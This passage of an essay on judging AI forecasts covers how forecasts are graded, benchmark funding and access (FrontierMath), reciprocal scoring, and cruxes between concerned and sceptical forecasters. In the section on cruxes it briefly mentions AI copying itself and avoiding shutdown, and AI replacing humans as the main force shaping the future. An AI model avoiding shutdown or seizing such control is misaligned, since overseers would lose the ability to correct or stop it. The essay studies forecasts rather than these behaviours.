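The question would also be hard to resolve, because its definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the economic value of different models and estimate how much more computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match a new one. Two panels could easily reach different answers. Because the pilot had only eight experts, one person's misreading could noticeably change their median. METR treats the results as only suggestive.

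Asking for explanations at least revealed the confusion. Organisers could also have forecasters restate the question, or work through an example, before giving a probability. But forecasters who spend an hour on one question will answer fewer, which makes the sample even smaller. Simpler questions take less time, but they may miss what people care about, and the dispute over LEAP's "best matching" scenarios shows that even short questions can mislead.

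Judges can also disagree about when a milestone was reached. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of AI Impacts' 2016 survey, calls it "hard and subjective" to decide exactly when AI first achieved something. The survey's median date for one milestone, sorting previously unknown objects into classes, was the middle of 2020. The reviewer chose 2021, which makes the surveyed researchers slightly too optimistic, but a judge who chose 2019 would have called them too pessimistic. Using several judges shows how much they disagree, but it means paying or persuading more people to do tedious work.

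### Who grades, and who pays

Many forecasters grade themselves. Kurzweil and the State of AI Report graded their own predictions generously, while the AI Futures Project chose the less flattering way to average its results for *AI 2027*. Readers can't assume that other forecasters will be as strict with themselves. Independent grading is slow, however. Armstrong's assessment of Kurzweil used thousands of grades from volunteers.

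AI companies also pay for some of the tests that settle forecasts about their own models. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except those for a planned set of 50 problems. It adds that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. The forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes an assurance that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One participant replied that the agreement should be in writing.

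None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but o3's score on FrontierMath changed the forecasts in AI Digest's survey, and outsiders could not be sure how much the score meant. Testing models on the 50 problems with secret solutions is a good safeguard, but a smaller test is less precise. A score of 40% has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 7 percentage points on 50 problems, compared with less than 3 on 300.

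Outside evaluators may also need a company's permission to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and says its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An evaluator who refused such terms could publish freely but would see much less private information.

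Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders test influential forecasting models. Their own RAND review shows why outside checks matter. Three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of it and human researchers checked the facts, but at least two claims in its chapter on the limits of forecasting don't hold up.

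Armstrong and Sotala wrote that expert predictions of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this result rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace traced the error to a column that recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. The analysis treated one of its labels, "expert authority", as meaning that the person was an expert. As a result, the five people with repeated entries were counted as both experts and non-experts.

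Armstrong's corrected comparison found that people working on human-level AI placed it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that the paper's broader case against expert predictions still holds, because the experts contradicted one another and many past predictions had failed. This argument is reasonable, but a review published ten years later should have mentioned the correction.

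The second claim is that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems both became public on the day it announced o3. Epoch AI says it announced the partnership around then, but it did not explain the access until about a month later. Human writers make both kinds of mistake, so the errors don't show that using language models was to blame. Neither error changes the review's main conclusions.

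Grace could find the spreadsheet error because the data were public, which Sotala considers a good reason for researchers to share data. Sharing is riskier for benchmarks because models can learn the answers, as they did with some of those in SWE-bench Verified, which was public. But errors can last longer in a private benchmark. Those in FrontierMath, which was mostly private, went uncorrected for about a year and a half. Letting a few outside reviewers see a private test is probably the best compromise, though everyone else then has to trust the reviewers.

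### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A forecast can influence the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation. The semiconductor industry then used it to plan research and investment, and companies worried about falling behind. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". People who extrapolated Moore's law deserve credit for being right, but their success doesn't show that they could predict a trend nobody was trying to maintain.

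AI benchmarks can become targets. Epoch AI reports that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, and that some forecasters expected fast progress for this reason. Those forecasters were partly predicting how much effort companies would put into the test.

A warning can prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow AI development and superintelligence then failed to arrive, the scenario would be wrong partly because people had taken it seriously. But this excuse would be available after any failure, and nobody could find out what would have happened without the scenario.

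Conditional forecasts are more practical than keeping predictions secret until the resolution date, which would prevent anyone from using them to prepare. A forecaster might give one probability for superintelligence by 2030 if governments restrict the training of large models, and another if they don't. Sarma and colleagues favor conditional questions because they show decision-makers what difference a policy might make. They also stop a forecaster from blaming a failure on a policy change after the fact. However, at least one of the two forecasts will never resolve, because its condition won't be met. Peterson's estimate for molecular manufacturing went untested for this reason.

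## Does accuracy over a few years show who is right about decades?

Many people would like to use short-term results to settle long-term arguments. Suppose Irene thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, and Jack thinks there is a 20% chance. Instead of waiting until 2100 to score them, we could compare their forecasts for the past three years and believe whoever did better.

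If Irene did better, believing her about 2100 means assuming that she was skilled and not just lucky, and we can't tell that from a handful of related AI questions. It also means assuming that her skill carries over to a different kind of question. Forecasters can predict next year's benchmark scores mostly by adjusting a trend, but they have no such trend for human extinction. Finally, the short-term questions must be relevant to her disagreement with Jack. If Jack did worse because he wrongly expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheap, that error is no reason to doubt him about AI.

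### The test in the 2022 tournament

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both near-term events and risks by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that accurate forecasters are no more likely to be optimists than pessimists. It could also mean that the accuracy scores contain too much luck to reveal a relationship. Luck weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

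> observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If reliability were 0.2 and the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk were 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so the test would miss this relationship more often than not. Nobody has published the actual reliability, but 38 questions, some of them closely connected, are unlikely to measure skill well.

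Combining forecasts on different subjects may also hide a link between accuracy on AI and worry about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median domain expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, and the two groups differed most about AI. The more worried experts did better on AI benchmarks but worse on climate technology, so the differences could cancel out. But a separate test for AI would depend on very few results, and someone who is right about benchmarks can still be wrong about extinction.

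More data might not help much. The tournament's report, as quoted by a commenter below the announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between those most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. The two sides therefore have trouble finding short-run questions they disagree on, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did when looking for a bet. Another commenter noticed that some forecasters who had done well in Scott Alexander's yearly contests saw more danger from AI than the average superforecaster did, but admitted that the sample was tiny and selective.

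The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would show whether the people who do well early still do well later.

### Forecasts that have had decades to resolve

Studying older forecasts avoids waiting decades for an answer, but Luke Muehlhauser learned little when he tried it in 2019. By then working for Open Philanthropy, he searched for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, his report for Open Philanthropy, says that most had the faults of RAND's and Kahn and Wiener's lists, such as vague wording, no probabilities and no baseline. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the sources disagreed and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since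 the organisers of the best-known studies he had seen never checked the results.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it was also flawed. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, and the researchers marked it 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

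He had more hope for the work of Philip Tetlock, who had collected political forecasts from experts since the 1980s. People often cite Tetlock's finding that expert accuracy declined toward chance about five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The experts' discrimination score, where higher is better, fell from 0.027 for forecasts one or two years ahead to 0.021 for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. Their calibration hardly changed.

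*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table shows the average Brier scores.

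| Subject and period | Share that happened | "No change" | Average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
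| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The "average rate" baseline gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that actually changed, so it benefits from hindsight. The nuclear experts still beat it easily over 25 years, with a skill of about 50%. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders did no better than other participants, although both groups beat the baselines.

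This is good evidence that some forecasts 25 years ahead can be useful, but weaker evidence that early accuracy predicts later accuracy. The nuclear experts were ahead after five years and after 25, but the periods overlap. Pakistan's tests in 1998 counted toward the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who expected them got credit three times. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan tested in response to India. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI is not slow-moving.

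The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The nuclear experts put it at 11% over 25 years, and the others put it at 18%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. Over 100 years, the experts gave 40% and the others 42%, so knowing which to trust hardly changes the answer. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse.

The same problem arises with any disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the true risk of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of going 25 years without a war is then 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A forecaster who correctly gives war a 22% chance over that period will therefore usually get a worse score than one who gives it no chance. A good record on disasters that didn't happen may show only that the forecaster takes few risks seriously.

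### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring avoids waiting for the outcome by rewarding people for predicting one another's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a procedure in which an organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into teams and asks them all the same question, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years. Each team predicts the median of another team's answers, and the organiser can score the predictions as soon as everyone has answered.

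If each team expects the others to look for the most accurate answer, its best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this answer as a Schelling point, a choice people make without communicating because each expects the others to make it. The organiser needs rules to stop teams from colluding or settling on an easy answer like 50%.

Reciprocal scoring has done well in one test. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper score based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But the comparison required questions with known outcomes, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

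The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement even when most people are wrong, which gives a forecaster with unusual knowledge good reason to hide it. Suppose someone in 2022 privately gave AI a 30% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 but knew that the superforecasters' median would be about 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, the penalty for answering honestly is (0.30 − 0.02)² = 0.078, and the penalty for answering 2% is zero. AI did win gold, so the honest answer would have had a Brier score of 0.49 and the 2% answer a score of 0.96, where lower is better.

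Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend trusting such scores only where they help predict real outcomes. The rule is sensible, but it limits the method most on questions about the distant future, which are the questions the method is meant for.

The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's views. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That may support the lower estimates, but people with common opinions can predict others well just by assuming that everyone agrees with them.

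### Questions that would change people's minds

Another approach is to look for cruxes, the near-term events that would most change each side's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

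They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the change was unrelated to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public having begun to notice AI risk after GPT-4's release.

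To find cruxes, participants estimated how likely an event was and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to average out to what she believes now:

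> 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would, in expectation, shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This is disappointing but not very surprising, because the two sides would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to remove most of their disagreement.

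Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes, so one side could be more accurate on nearly all the AI forecasts resolved so far without persuading the other. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow: the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

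The institute expects most of the questions to resolve in 2030, and it does not appear to have announced a ruling on the METR crux. Even after the questions resolve, participants may not change their minds as much as they predicted, because people can usually find a reason why a result doesn't count. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opponents state in advance how much each result would change their views, as Christiano did before the Olympiad bet. Reviewers would then grade the explanations of anyone who didn't change their views as promised.

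### Checking forecasts against each other

A grader can sometimes find an error in a forecast without knowing any outcome. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 25% chance of arriving by 2050, at least one number is wrong, because arriving by 2040 also counts as arriving by 2050. AI Impacts' survey respondents, as a group, were similarly inconsistent about the full automation of labour.

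Correcting an inconsistency can improve a forecaster's score whatever happens. Suppose someone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 40% chance of not arriving by then, which adds up to 110%. Taking five points off each makes them consistent:

| Forecasts | Total Brier score if AGI arrives | Total Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.245 | 0.845 |

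Tetlock and colleagues checked whether people's estimates grew sensibly as the period got longer. If a risk stays constant, with a chance *f* in each period, the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* periods is:

> 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If a risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Most people whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. The nuclear experts came closest to it, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest that more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. The evidence is thin, since expertise made no statistically significant difference to how well people followed the formula. Real risks can rise or fall over time, so departing from the formula isn't always a mistake.

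These checks can expose careless forecasters, but they can't settle the argument between Irene and Jack. Irene can give extinction a 1% chance and survival 99%, Jack can give them 20% and 80%, and both forecasts pass.

### Metaculus' changing date for AGI

A forecast that changes a lot may look inconsistent too. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus was that the first general AI system was roughly 50 years away. By the end of 2024 the median was about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

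Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and these forecasters learned a great deal about AI while their estimate moved from about 2070 to 2031. The move therefore doesn't prove that they didn't know what they were doing. A large revision is somewhat surprising, but good forecasters will make one now and then. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, up to a fifth of those forecasts could later rise to 50%. Half of the events in that fifth would then happen, and they would make up 10% of the total.

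A long series of revisions in one direction, as in the AI Impacts surveys, is more suspicious. Even that wouldn't show that the latest date is right, because forecasters could revise in the same direction whether they were following evidence or fashion. The people forecasting on Metaculus may also have changed. If the first general AI system arrives after 2051, the 2020 median will have been closer than the 2026 median.
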